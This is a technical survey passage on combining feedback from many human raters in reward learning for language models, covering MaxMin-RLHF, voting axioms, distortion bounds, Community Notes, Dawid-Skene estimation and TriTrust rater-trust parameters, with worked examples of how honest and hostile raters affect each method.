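On an egalitarian view, a society should be judged by how its worst-off members fare. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, apply this view to groups of raters. They first prove that a policy trained on a single reward must fall short of the best policy for a group by at least an amount proportional to

$$\epsilon\,(1-\eta),$$

where $\eta$ is the group's share of the feedback and $\epsilon$ measures how much more its preferences stand out than those of the other groups. Small groups with unusual preferences therefore lose most.

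Their alternative needs a record of which rater gave each label, but not of which group the rater belongs to:

1. Start with a fixed number of reward models.
2. Assign each rater to the model that gives that rater's labels the highest probability.
3. Refit each model to the labels of its own raters, and repeat until the assignments settle.
4. Train the policy in rounds. In each round, find the group with the lowest expected reward and improve the policy for that group.

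In the larger of two experiments, GPT-4 simulated users from two groups with different preferences, and the policy was a 7-billion-parameter model. The researchers varied the ratio of the two groups and measured how often the single reward model predicted each group's choices. They also measured how often each group's simulated judge preferred the trained policy to the starting model.

| Training | Reward accuracy: majority | Reward accuracy: minority | Win rate: majority | Win rate: minority |
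|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward, 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Single reward, 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| Worst-off group | – | – | 57.5% | 60.0% |

At 10:1, the single reward model predicted the minority's choices less accurately than a coin toss would. The clustering started from two equal groups, so the fairest comparison for the last row is the 1:1 row, where the second group gains 8 points. With 50 test prompts, each win rate has a sampling error of about 7 points, but the second group also gained in the two other pairs of groups tested. The clustering sorted every user correctly after four rounds, but GPT-4 simulated these users from written descriptions of their preferences, and real people would be harder to sort.

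None of these raters was hostile, but a hostile rater would have great power under this objective. Suppose we add a third output, C, to the ten-rater case, and the nine honest raters give it a 1. The tenth rater, now hostile, reports 0 for A, 0 for B and 10 for C. The lowest scores for A, B and C are then 0, 0 and 1, so C wins, although its average is 1.9 and A's is 7.2. If every rater counts as a separate group, one hostile rater can make any output win as long as nobody else scores it at 0.

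Clustering reduces this power because a lone rater has to join an existing group, where other people's labels outnumber theirs. But a team of hostile raters large enough to determine a group's reward model gains as much power as a real group of any size. Developers can keep out fake groups by allowing only a few clusters, but this also merges small honest minorities into larger groups. The objective also lacks a shared zero for the groups' rewards, so which group counts as worst off depends on constants the developers choose.

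### Voting axioms

Developers can list conditions that any acceptable rule must meet, instead of choosing a quantity to maximise. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) takes two such conditions from voting theory. *Pareto optimality* requires that A get a higher reward than B if every rater prefers A to B. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires the rule to return a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, whenever the reward model can produce one.

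They prove that a linear reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry loss, or with a wide range of similar losses, can fail both conditions. Their proof contains a wrong value, which Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, say is correctable. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, give a smaller counterexample, and the following case adapts it. Two raters care only about detail and a third only about brevity. Each compares every pair of these four outputs:

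| Output | Detail | Brevity | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Improved P | 0.001 | 0.001 | −0.002 |
| Q | 0.1 | −0.62 | 0.52 |
| R | 2 | −2.88 | 0.88 |

All three raters prefer the improved P to P, since it is slightly better on both features. On every other pair, the more detailed output wins by two votes to one. The scores that match those votes best rise from P to Q to R, and a linear model can produce them only with a weight of about −1 on each feature. The improved P therefore scores below P. The outputs in the unanimous comparison are nearly identical, so it barely affects the loss and can't prevent this. Hollender and Kraiczy explain that comparisons between very different outputs, or in directions that occur often in the data, have more influence on the fit.

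A more flexible reward model doesn't remove the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that Pareto optimality can still fail for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of 2 or more and suitable limits on the parameters. Each such model fails on at least one dataset, but the proofs don't show that such datasets are common. Changing the data can help. Under some further assumptions, a linear fit satisfies Pareto optimality if the differences between compared outputs all have the same length and are spread evenly across all directions, but the fit can still contradict a consistent majority.

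Ge and colleagues instead change the rule. They start from the Copeland rule, which counts majority wins, and fill the ranking from the top. For each position, they choose the output with the most wins among those that a linear reward could place there without reversing a unanimous preference. The new rule satisfies both axioms. It needs only the majority's choice on each pair and a list of the unanimous pairs, but it assumes that a linear reward could reproduce each rater's own ranking.

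Nasipuri and colleagues drop that assumption and measure how far the reward must depart from a linear one to satisfy the axioms. They add a separate correction to each output's score and use an optimisation program to keep the total correction as small as possible. These corrections exist only for outputs in the dataset, so a second program also penalises the linear part for each comparison it gets wrong. On a real dataset with labels from individual annotators, the linear part violated the axioms 16% less often than an ordinary linear Bradley-Terry fit, which still left more than four fifths of the violations.

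A single faulty rater can make Pareto optimality useless by giving the opposite answer on every pair where the others agree, because the condition only applies to unanimous pairs. Hollender and Kraiczy note that unanimity becomes unlikely with many raters, even if none acts in bad faith. They think the condition suits a different use, in which each "voter" is a written principle such as helpfulness or harmlessness.

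Majority consistency is much harder to attack, since one rater can change the majority only on pairs that are within a vote of a tie. In the ten-rater case, it requires A however badly A harms the tenth rater, so the condition that resists one lying rater also gives no weight to how severely an honest one is harmed.

### What comparisons can't reveal

The distortion bound of Gölz and colleagues, introduced earlier, limits how much average utility a policy loses because comparisons show the direction of preferences better than their strength. The example behind the bound has the same structure as the ten-rater example. Suppose 20% of raters get a utility of 1 from one special output and 0 from any other. The other 80% get 0 from the special output and 0.1 from each of the others. If they all choose by the Bradley-Terry formula with $\beta = 5$, the special output wins half of its comparisons,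 because the minority almost always chooses it and the majority still chooses it 38% of the time.

The raters therefore split 50:50 on every pair of outputs. The special output has an average utility of 0.20 and each of the others has 0.08, but with one comparison from each rater, no method can do better than guess which output is special. When there are many outputs, the guess will nearly always be wrong.

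Gölz and colleagues prove a matching guarantee for Nash learning from human feedback. The proof replaces the logistic curve with a straight-line bound. For any utilities $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1,

$$\sigma\big(\beta(u-v)\big)-\tfrac12 \;\le\; \beta\,(L\,u-\ell\,v), \qquad L=\tfrac14,\quad \ell=\frac{\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac12}{\beta}.$$

Let $u$ be a rater's utility for the learned policy's output and $v$ the rater's utility for the best possible policy's output. The learned policy wins at least half of the raters' comparisons against any rival, so the left-hand side averages at least zero. The right-hand side must then also average at least zero, so the learned policy's average utility is at least $\ell/L$ times that of the best possible policy. For $\beta=5$ this ratio is 39%.

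The proof assumes honest raters, but the same steps show how much damage faulty ones can do. If they supply at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels on every pair, the guaranteed average utility falls by at most

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{\beta(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

With one faulty rater in ten and $\beta=5$, the guarantee drops by 0.044 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a small loss when the best policy is worth 0.9, but in the example with the special output the best policy is worth only 0.20, and the guarantee drops from 0.079 to 0.035. The bound also applies only to the average, so it does not guarantee a good result for any particular minority.

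### Separate outputs for separate groups

If the system can give different people different answers, much of the conflict disappears. A developer could serve B to the tenth rater and A to everyone else. If the tenth rater lied, only that rater would get the worse answer.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the work of Gölz and colleagues in this direction. Its policy takes the user's groups as input, and groups may overlap. The method keeps one distribution over outputs for each group. When a user arrives, it combines the distributions for that user's groups, then updates them from the user's single comparison. Training a separate policy for each group would fail because a user who belongs to several groups can receive only one answer. Treating every combination of groups separately would work in principle, but $K$ groups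 can have up to $2^K$ combinations, each with few raters.

Gölz and colleagues proved a distortion bound for the whole population. With enough data, the same bound holds for every group, measured against the best single distribution for that group. If nearly all members of a group have the same favourite output, and the limit on drift allows the policy to produce it, the group's distortion approaches 1, which means no loss. The remaining error depends on how many raters the group has. A group that makes up 1% of the population needs a total panel 100 times as large to reach the precision the whole population gets.

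Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. In the worst-served group, the best fixed distribution gave 8% more average utility than their policy. With Nash learning for the whole population, the gap was 28%. They used a formula to generate the training comparisons from the ratings, so the data met the theory's assumption about how people choose.

Small groups are the most vulnerable to faulty raters. If ten hostile raters claim membership of a group with ten honest members, they supply half of that group's labels, however large the whole panel is. Developers must also specify the groups in advance and know which group each user belongs to, both in training and in use. Giving groups separate answers helps only when an answer mainly affects the person who receives it. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon would rate those instructions highly, and the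 people whom the weapon might injure have no influence on that user's reward.

### Agreement across groups that usually disagree

Other systems look for outputs that opposed groups both accept. The best-known example is Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X attach explanatory notes to misleading posts. Other users rate the notes, and a note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. In simplified form, the algorithm predicts rater $e$'s rating of note $n$ as

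$$\mu + b_e + b_n + f_e f_n.$$

Here $\mu$ is an overall average, and $b_e$ adjusts for how generous or strict the rater is. The rater's position on a spectrum of viewpoints is $f_e$, which the algorithm infers from past ratings, and $f_n$ indicates which end of the spectrum the note appeals to. The term $b_n$ is the remaining approval, which viewpoint doesn't explain, and a note appears only if its $b_n$ is high.

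Suppose that 80 raters are at one end of the spectrum and 20 are at the other. The larger group approves of one note 90% of the time and the smaller group 20%, while both approve of a second note 60% of the time. The first note has the higher average approval, 76% to 60%. If the two ends are placed at +1 and −1, the first note's ratings become 55% shared approval plus or minus 35 points for viewpoint. The second note has 60% shared approval, so it ranks higher on that measure, even though the raters who prefer the first note outnumber the others four to one.

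This approach uses the raters' history of agreement, which the ten pairs of scores don't contain. If the tenth rater has often disagreed with the other nine, the algorithm treats the low score for A as an objection from an opposing group and gives it a lot of weight. If the tenth rater usually agrees with them, it treats the same score as noise. This helps a minority that has often disagreed with the majority before, but a person with a rare allergy has no such record, so the algorithm would probably discount their score.

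A hostile rater can exploit the same mechanism by first rating other notes the way one side would. Their later ratings can then pass for that side's support for a bad note, or its objection to a good one. If few people from that side rate a particular note, a handful of accounts may be enough to do this, so a mechanism that protects against a large hostile majority can still be exploited by a small hostile group. In reward learning, developers also need a way to rank outputs when none has broad agreement, because a chatbot has to produce some reply, whereas Community Notes can leave a post without a note.

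### How much disagreement is error

A single low score is more credible if most disagreement between raters reflects real differences. We can't tell whether it does from the rate of disagreement alone. If four raters all hold the same view and each makes an independent mistake on 10% of pairs, at least one will dissent on 34% of pairs. That is similar to the 39% and 24% that Zhang, Wang and colleagues found in the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 datasets.

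Their finding that most disagreements involved matters such as length or an ambiguous request is stronger evidence. But the researchers inferred the causes from the texts and labels, and a careless rater can also disagree with others about a response that happens to be long. Wu's experiment, in which most people did not notice that he had swapped their choices, suggests that many raters may also have no firm preference on some pairs, so that their labels are neither a minority's considered view nor a mistake in reporting one.

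When Brodkey and colleagues let the policy use group membership, distortion on held-out coffee ratings fell in every group they evaluated. If people's ratings had differed only through carelessness, knowing a person's group wouldn't have helped to predict them. At least some of the disagreement was therefore systematic, as one would expect for coffee. The successful clustering in MaxMin-RLHF isn't comparable evidence, because its simulated users were designed to differ.

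These findings argue against treating every dissenting label as noise. They help less with the tenth rater, who may be reporting harm rather than a dislike of the style. Suppose 2% of raters who were not harmed by an output still give it a 0, through carelessness or dishonesty. If outputs like A harm 5% of people, and all of them report it, a 0 has a 72% chance of being a true report. If such outputs harm one person in 1,000, the chance is about 5%. A developer would need to estimate both rates for that kind of output, and can't do so from how often raters disagree about length.

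## Estimating how far to trust each rater

Developers who know which rater gave each label can estimate how reliable each rater is without knowing the right answer to any item. Raters who are usually right must often agree with each other, so patterns of agreement contain information about accuracy. Estimates of the raters' reliability and of the right answers depend on each other, so developers usually guess one, use it to estimate the other, and repeat.

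### Dawid and Skene's method

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed this approach for patient records, which contain errors even when nobody has the true answers to check them against. Their model gives each rater $m$ a table of error rates, in which $\theta_m^{jk}$ is the probability that the rater answers $j$ when the right answer is $k$. If raters make their errors independently, the probability that $k$ is the right answer for item $i$ is

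$$P(y_i = k \mid \text{labels}) \propto \pi_k \prod_m \theta_m^{z_{im}k},$$

where $z_{im}$ is rater $m$'s label and $\pi_k$ is the share of items whose right answer is $k$. Once we have these probabilities, we can estimate the error rates by counting, with each item weighted by the chance that its answer is $k$:

$$\theta_m^{jk} = \frac{\sum_{i:\,z_{im}=j} P(y_i = k \mid \text{labels})}{\sum_i P(y_i = k \mid \text{labels})}.$$

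The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm alternates between the two formulas until the numbers settle. Dawid and Skene called it "slow but sure".

Suppose three raters compare outputs A and B in each of five pairs. For simplicity, assume that each rater's accuracy is the same whether A or B is better, and that A and B are equally likely to be better.

| Pair | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Chance that A is better: start | After one round |
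|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | 100% | 86% |
| 2 | A | A | B | 67% | 83% |
| 3 | B | B | A | 33% | 17% |
| 4 | A | A | B | 67% | 83% |
| 5 | B | A | B | 33% | 39% |

One round works as follows:

1. Start with the share of raters who chose A.
2. Estimate each rater's accuracy as the average chance that their labels are right. For rater 1 this is $(1 + 4 \times \tfrac23)/5 = 73\%$. Rater 2 gets 67% and rater 3 gets 53%.
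3. Convert the accuracies to odds, which are 2.75, 2 and 1.14. For each pair, multiply the odds of the raters who chose A and divide by the odds of those who chose B. For pair 2 this gives $2.75 \times 2/1.14 = 4.8$, or a chance of 83%.

The second round estimates the accuracies at 79%, 75% and 40%. Rater 3 is now below 50%, so a vote from rater 3 counts as evidence for the other output. This changes the answer to pair 5, where raters 1 and 3 had outvoted rater 2. Rater 3's vote for B now counts against B, and A becomes the more likely answer, at 54%. If the rounds continue, the estimates approach 80% for rater 1, 100% for rater 2 and 20% for rater 3. Five pairs are far too few to justify such conclusions, and a real application would need many more labels from each rater.

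With enough labels, three raters are sufficient in this simple version. Let $a_m$ be rater $m$'s accuracy and let $x_m = 2a_m - 1$, which runs from −1 for a rater who is always wrong to 1 for one who is always right. For raters 1 and 2, the rate of agreement minus the rate of disagreement is $c_{12} = x_1 x_2$. The three pairs of raters give three such products, so

$$x_1^2 = \frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}}.$$

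If the three pairs of raters agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of items, the products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Then $x_1^2 = 0.64$, and the positive root, $x_1 = 0.8$, gives the first rater an accuracy of 90%. The other two accuracies are 80% and 70%. But $x_1$ could also be $-0.8$, and accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce exactly the same agreement. Choosing between the two solutions requires information beyond the labels, and the same problem arises in reward learning.

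Estimating each rater's accuracy can improve on a majority vote. *A Permutation-based Model for Crowd Labeling* (2016) proves that majority voting uses labels inefficiently when the Dawid-Skene model is true. The advantage can disappear when the model is false. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) describes a case with two types of item in which the error of a majority vote falls exponentially, while the error of Dawid-Skene falls no faster than a power of the number of items. The model also assumes that raters make errors independently, so two raters who make the same mistakes will appear to confirm each other. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) adds that EM can stop at a solution that isn't the best one.

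Some later models let items vary in difficulty. GLAD, for example, sets the probability of a correct label to $\sigma(\alpha_m \beta_i)$, where $\alpha_m$ is the rater's ability and $\beta_i$ is how easy the item is, in the notation of *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026). *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) also models how well an item separates good raters from poor ones and how easy the item is to guess. These additions are realistic, but according to *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021), it is unclear whether labels determine the parameters of models with both difficulty and ability.

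### Trainers with different skills

Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, used EM to estimate the reliability of people who train a game-playing program by marking its actions right or wrong. Each trainer has a consistency $C$, the probability that a mark is correct, and each "right" mark multiplies an action's odds of being the best one by $C/(1-C)$. A "right" mark from a trainer with $C = 0.8$ multiplies the odds by 4, and one from a trainer with $C = 0.2$ divides them by 4.

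To estimate $C$, the method compares the marks with the current probability $P$ that the action is the best one:

$$C = \frac{P h^{+} + (1-P)\,h^{-}}{h^{+} + h^{-}},$$

where $h^{+}$ and $h^{-}$ are the numbers of "right" and "wrong" marks. Suppose a trainer has marked an action right three times and wrong once. If $P$ is 0.9, the estimate of $C$ is 0.7, and if $P$ is 0.1, it is 0.3. The method then averages these estimates over the situations the program meets.

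Yamagata and colleagues tested this method on a small version of Pac-Man with eight simulated trainers, whose consistencies ranged from 0.2 to 0.9. The estimates converged to the true values, and the program scored higher than one that assumed a consistency of 0.8 for every trainer. When the program had only one trainer, a trainer with a consistency of 0.2 helped about as much as one with 0.8, because reliably wrong feedback is as informative as reliably right feedback.

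Estimating how far to trust each trainer was easier in the game than it would be for a chatbot. The probability $P$ depends partly on the program's own experience of winning and losing points, so the score provides a check on quality that is independent of the trainers. In principle, it could be used to identify hostile trainers even if they were the majority. RLHF is mostly used where no such score exists.

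### Why a less rational rater can be more informative

Raters choose less consistently when a preference is weak, so their mistakes help show how large the reward gap between two outputs is. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) gives each rater, or "teacher", a known rationality $\beta$, which plays the same role as the precision introduced earlier. The rater prefers A to B with probability $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the reward gap. A perfectly rational rater makes no mistakes, so their answers show which output is better but not by how much.

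Fisher information, a standard measure of how much one answer helps to estimate a quantity, makes this precise. For the gap $\Delta$, it is

$$\beta^2\,\sigma(\beta\Delta)\big(1-\sigma(\beta\Delta)\big).$$

For a given gap $\Delta$, a rater's answer gives the most information about the gap when $\beta\Delta$ is about 2.4, at which point the rater picks the better output 92% of the time. If the gap is 1, one answer from a rater with $\beta = 2.4$ is as informative as nearly 100 answers from a rater with $\beta = 10$, who almost never makes a mistake.

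A less rational rater can be more informative once the learner roughly knows the gap in reward between two outputs. Before that, a more rational rater is usually better, because the learner first has to find out which output has the higher reward. Barnett and colleagues' algorithm therefore chooses, for each question, the rater whose answer should most improve the current estimate. They tested it on simulated restaurant recommendations with 21 raters, whose rationalities ranged from 0 to 4. Over 100 questions, the algorithm learned the reward more accurately than a rule that always asked the most rational rater. It began with highly rational raters and moved to less rational ones as its estimates narrowed.

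The result depends on knowing $\beta$, because comparisons alone determine only the product $\beta\Delta$. Barnett and colleagues assume the values of $\beta$ are given and leave estimating them to future work. They also assume all raters share one reward function, so the mistakes are random and no rater is hostile.

### TriTrust-PBRL: a trust parameter for each rater

TriTrust-PBRL, the method of Hosseini and colleagues, learns the reward and the raters' reliability together. (PBRL stands for preference-based reinforcement learning.) The probability that rater $k$ prefers output $i$ to output $j$ is

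$$P_k(i \succ j) = \sigma\big(\alpha_k\,(R(i) - R(j))\big),$$

where $R$ is a reward function shared by all raters. This is the precision formula again, except that the trust parameter $\alpha_k$ is unknown and can be zero, for a rater who answers at random, or negative, for one who tends to prefer the worse output.

Training adjusts $R$ and the trust parameters by gradient descent to make the recorded labels more probable. Let $\Delta$ be the current reward gap $R(i)-R(j)$, and let $y$ be 1 if the rater preferred $i$ and 0 otherwise. Each step moves $\alpha_k$ in the direction of

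$$\sum \big(y - \sigma(\alpha_k \Delta)\big)\,\Delta,$$

summed over the rater's comparisons. Suppose a rater has judged ten pairs and the current reward gap is 1 in each. If $\alpha_k$ starts at zero:

- A rater who agrees with the current reward on eight pairs gives a sum of $8 \times \tfrac12 - 2 \times \tfrac12 = 3$, so trust rises. It stops when the model predicts 80% agreement, at $\alpha_k = 1.39$.
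- A rater who agrees on five pairs gives a sum of zero, so trust stays where it is.
- A rater who agrees on two pairs gives a sum of −3, and trust falls to −1.39.

The gradient of a label's log-likelihood with respect to the reward gap $\Delta$ is $\alpha_k\,(y - \sigma(\alpha_k\Delta))$, so a label has no effect on the reward when the rater's trust $\alpha_k$ is zero, and moves the gap away from the rater's choice when trust is negative. The method can therefore learn as much from a rater who always gives the wrong answer as from one who always gives the right one.

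The basic version had three problems in practice, and Hosseini and colleagues made a change for each:

- *Trust can grow without limit.* A rater who agreed on all ten pairs above would keep pushing $\alpha_k$ up. The method replaces it with $\tilde\alpha_k = \tanh(\alpha_k)$, which stays between −1 and 1.
- *Early learning is slow*, because all the trust values are close to zero. The method divides each $\tilde\alpha_k$ by the largest magnitude among the raters, so at least one rater always has a trust of 1 or −1.
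- *The reward model can fit the noise in random labels.* The method multiplies each rater's part of the loss by $K|\tilde\alpha_k|/\sum_j|\tilde\alpha_j|$, where $K$ is the number of raters.

Four raters with raw trust values of 2, 1.5, 0.01 and −2 have normalised values of 1, 0.94, 0.01 and −1, and weights in the loss of 1.36, 1.27, 0.01 and 1.36. The rater with negative trust has as much influence as the most trusted one, but in the opposite direction, and the random rater, whose trust is near zero, has almost none.

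The gradient argument holds only if the current reward is roughly right, which it isn't at the start of training. Every trust parameter starts at +0.01, and normalisation raises all of them to 1, so the first step is an ordinary pooled fit. If four raters give equally many labels, and three are reliable while the fourth reverses every answer, 75% of the labels are correct. The reward should then improve enough for the fourth rater's trust to fall below zero.

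### What the comparisons determine

Hosseini and colleagues prove that, given enough labels, the comparisons determine the reward and the trust values up to a change of scale and origin, on two conditions:

- A chain of comparisons links every output to every other, using only raters whose trust isn't zero.
- A chain of overlap links every such rater to every other. Two neighbours in the chain must have judged the same pair, and its outputs must differ in reward.

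As with scores, having raters judge some of the same pairs puts them on a common scale. Suppose one rater prefers A to B 88% of the time, so trust times the reward gap is 2, and another prefers A 73% of the time, so the product is 1. The reward gap is the same for both, so the first rater's trust must be twice the second's. If they had judged different pairs, the difference could have come from the reward gaps instead.

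No two raters in the experiments judged the same pair, so the theorem doesn't apply. Hosseini and colleagues report that the method separated the raters anyway. This probably worked because all the raters' labels trained a single neural network, which linked similar outputs.

### Experiments with simulated robots

The researchers simulated four raters for three tasks. Three of the raters were reliable, and the fourth either reversed every answer or answered at random. They compared TriTrust with PEBBLE, which pools all the labels, and with two methods that try to limit the effect of bad labels. A robot trained on the true reward gave the best possible result.

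With one reversing rater, TriTrust came close to the best possible result on Sweep-Into, where a robot arm pushes an object into a target area, while PEBBLE failed to learn the task. On a door-opening task, TriTrust's success rate stayed high while PEBBLE's fell sharply. On Cheetah-Run, a running task, TriTrust beat the other methods but did not match training on the true reward, and its trust values were still changing when training ended. TriTrust's advantage was smaller with one random rater. RIME, which filters out suspicious labels, did about as well as TriTrust on Sweep-Into for much of training, and all the methods did about equally well on Cheetah-Run.

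The fourth task, Walker-Walk, had five raters and varied both the panel and the number of comparisons. The highest possible score is 1,000.

| Reliable | Random | Reversing | 500 comparisons | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 891 | 924 | 938 | 943 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 853 | 835 | 931 | 951 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 660 | 574 | 948 | 954 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 454 | 544 | 872 | 949 |
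| 3 | 1 | 1 | 210 | 377 | 921 | 944 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 65 | 112 | 945 | 954 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 381 | 272 | 314 | 942 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 197 | 197 | 829 | 66 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 74 | 56 | 188 | 24 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 36 | 28 | 17 | 14 |

With three reliable raters and 500 comparisons, adding two reversing raters did much more harm than adding two random ones (65 against 454). With 5,000 comparisons, the reversing raters did less harm than the random ones (945 against 872), as we would expect if the method had by then learned to reverse their labels. When reversing raters outnumbered reliable ones, more data did not help.

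The result for the panel with two reliable raters, two random ones and one who reversed every answer is more worrying. The score rose to 829 but then fell to 66 with 10,000 comparisons, even though the reliable raters outnumbered the reversing one. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that early mistakes in the reward led the robot to collect unhelpful data. They did not run the other methods on Walker-Walk, so the table doesn't show how much of the success with many comparisons came from the trust parameters.

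The simulated hostile raters were also unusually easy to exploit because they reversed every answer. A saboteur who told the truth on 80% of pairs and lied on the few that mattered would earn high positive trust. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that one number per rater is too simple if reliability varies between situations, and suggest letting trust depend on the comparison.

### The sign ambiguity

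More data could not rescue the panel with a hostile majority, because the labels fit two opposite explanations equally well. If we multiply every reward and every trust parameter by −1, the probability of each label stays the same:

$$\sigma\big((-\alpha_k)(-\Delta)\big) = \sigma(\alpha_k\Delta).$$

With two reliable raters and three who reverse every answer, the true reward with trust values of 1, 1, −1, −1 and −1 gives every possible dataset the same probability as the reversed reward with trust values of −1, −1, 1, 1 and 1. No number of comparisons can therefore distinguish the two solutions. Hosseini and colleagues prove that normalisation fixes the scale of the trust values but not their sign. This is the same ambiguity as the two square roots in the Dawid-Skene example.

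TriTrust starts every rater's trust at a positive value, so the reward it learns usually agrees with the majority. Hosseini and colleagues say that reliable raters must be in the majority for the method to identify raters correctly. But the loss is a sum over comparisons, so at the start the majority of labels matters rather than the majority of raters. A hostile rater who supplies 60% of the labels could therefore determine the sign of the learned reward alone, even in a panel of ten.

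The method is also risky when raters honestly want different things. If most raters like detailed answers and a few like brief ones, the method may give the few negative trust and then count their votes for brevity as votes for detail. Hosseini and colleagues say that such differences are natural among users of language models but typically not a concern in robotics, where the goal is more standardised.

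A few known answers may be enough to resolve the ambiguity. Suppose the correct version of the fitted reward ranks 90% of pairs correctly, so the reversed version ranks 10% correctly. If developers verify the answers to five randomly chosen pairs and keep the version that gets more of them right, they will choose correctly 99% of the time. Five answers are enough only if they apply to the whole dataset. If two groups of raters judge unrelated subjects and share no items, the fitted reward could be reversed for one group and not the other, so developers need known answers in both subjects. Letting trust vary by topic, as Hosseini and colleagues suggest, could create the same need within a single group. Known answers also don't protect against a rater who starts answering dishonestly after the check.

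### Learning weights from an answer key

With more than a few known answers, developers can learn directly how to combine the raters. Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, did this with ten AI judges, each of which scored one quality of an answer, such as truthfulness or clarity. For the answer key, they had a language model imitate 14 kinds of person, including a child, a professor and a chief executive. For each of 2,000 answers from UltraFeedback, they chose one of these personas at random to give a rating. They then trained a model on 80% of the data to predict this rating from the ten judges' scores, and tested it on the rest.

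The table shows $R^2$, the share of the variation in ratings that each method explained:

| Method | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 0.353 |
| Mean of ten judges | 0.498 |
| Small neural network | 0.578 |
| Generalised additive model | 0.575 |

A generalised additive model fits a separate curve to each judge's scores and adds the results. It did nearly as well as the neural network, and developers can inspect the curves. Much of the remaining error came from differences between the personas. With the average of all 14 ratings as the target, the additive model's $R^2$ rose to 0.695.

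Sprejer and colleagues then distorted the judges' scores, for example by making them too generous, too harsh or rarely extreme. The $R^2$ of the simple mean fell by up to 40%, while the learned models stayed fairly stable. They explain that the learned models estimate how each judge uses the scale. That explanation works if the models are trained on the distorted scores. A fixed model can't correct for a judge that changes after training, so developers would need to retrain the model with fresh labels.

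Errors in the answer key did more harm. The researchers replaced some of the personas with distorted versions and measured the effect on the learned models. With random errors of about 3 points on a 10-point scale, $R^2$ stayed above 0.50 even when 30% of the personas were affected. With half the personas consistently rating too high or too low, or compressing their ratings into the range from 2 to 8, $R^2$ fell below 0.40. The learned models are trained on the key as if it were correct, so they also learn its consistent errors.

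The learned weights also depend on whose ratings the model is trained to predict. The additive model gave little importance to the harmlessness judge, which Sprejer and colleagues call concerning for safety-critical uses. The judge could still be reliable, since its scores may have done little to help predict these personas' ratings on ordinary prompts but could be the most important scores on a dangerous one. All the ratings in the study came from language models, so it doesn't show how well the learned weights would predict human ratings.

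### Rater embeddings

A single trust value can't describe a rater who is careful about facts but too fond of long answers. *Continuous Adversarial Quality Assurance* (2023), a post on the Alignment Forum, proposes that the reward model learn a *rater embedding*, a list of numbers for each rater, and use it to predict how that rater would judge any output. Developers could then study how the predictions vary between raters before deciding how to combine them.

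In the simplest version, the probability that rater $e$ approves of output $x$ is

$$\sigma\big(v(x) + b_e(x)\big),$$

where $v(x)$ is the output's true value and $b_e(x)$ is the rater's personal bias. Developers would fit both to the ratings and train the policy on $v$ alone. The post offers this as a naive example and reports no experiments.

Ratings alone don't determine how much of each rating is the output's true value and how much is the rater's bias. If we add any amount $c(x)$ to an output's true value and subtract it from every rater's bias on that output, the predicted ratings stay the same. Suppose three raters give an answer 1, 2 and 3. The true value could be 2, with biases of −1, 0 and 1, or it could be 0, with biases of 1, 2 and 3.

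Developers therefore need a further assumption. They could assume that each rater is equally generous or strict about every output. The scores that raters give to the same outputs would then show who is more generous than whom. When raters compare outputs instead of scoring them, a constant bias like this cancels out, but the assumption leaves out the biases that matter most in comparisons, such as a preference for longer outputs.

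Alternatively, developers could let each rater's bias vary between outputs and penalise large biases. Minimising the sum of squared biases makes $v$ the mean of the raters' evaluations, while minimising the sum of absolute biases makes it the median. The split therefore has the same weaknesses as the mean or the median. Under either penalty, a bias that all the raters share becomes part of $v$, because this makes every personal bias smaller.

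The post also suggests having a more reliable rater judge some of the same items. Developers could pay the other raters by how well they match this rater, or weight their labels by how likely the reliable rater is to agree. The extra judgements supply the missing information about the split, provided developers are willing to define true value as what the reliable rater would say.

The post proposes choosing the items for this check either by sampling the ratings at random or by generating conversations on which the raters are likely to disagree. The random sample is better for estimating a rater's overall reliability. If a rater matches the reliable one on 80% of 50 random items, the estimate has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. Conversations designed to cause disagreement should reveal more errors per item, but they would make every rater look less reliable than they are on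 ordinary work.

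## Raters who misreport to steer the result

Suppose three raters want a chatbot's formality set to 2, 5 and 6 on a scale with no limits. If developers take the mean, honest reports give 4.33, but the rater who wants 2 can report −5 and bring the mean to exactly 2. If developers take the median, honest reports give 5, and the same rater can't bring it closer to 2, because any report up to 5 leaves the median at 5 and a higher report raises it.

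An aggregation rule is *strategyproof* if no rater can get a result they prefer by misreporting, whatever the others report. It is *ε-strategyproof* if no rater can gain more than ε by misreporting.

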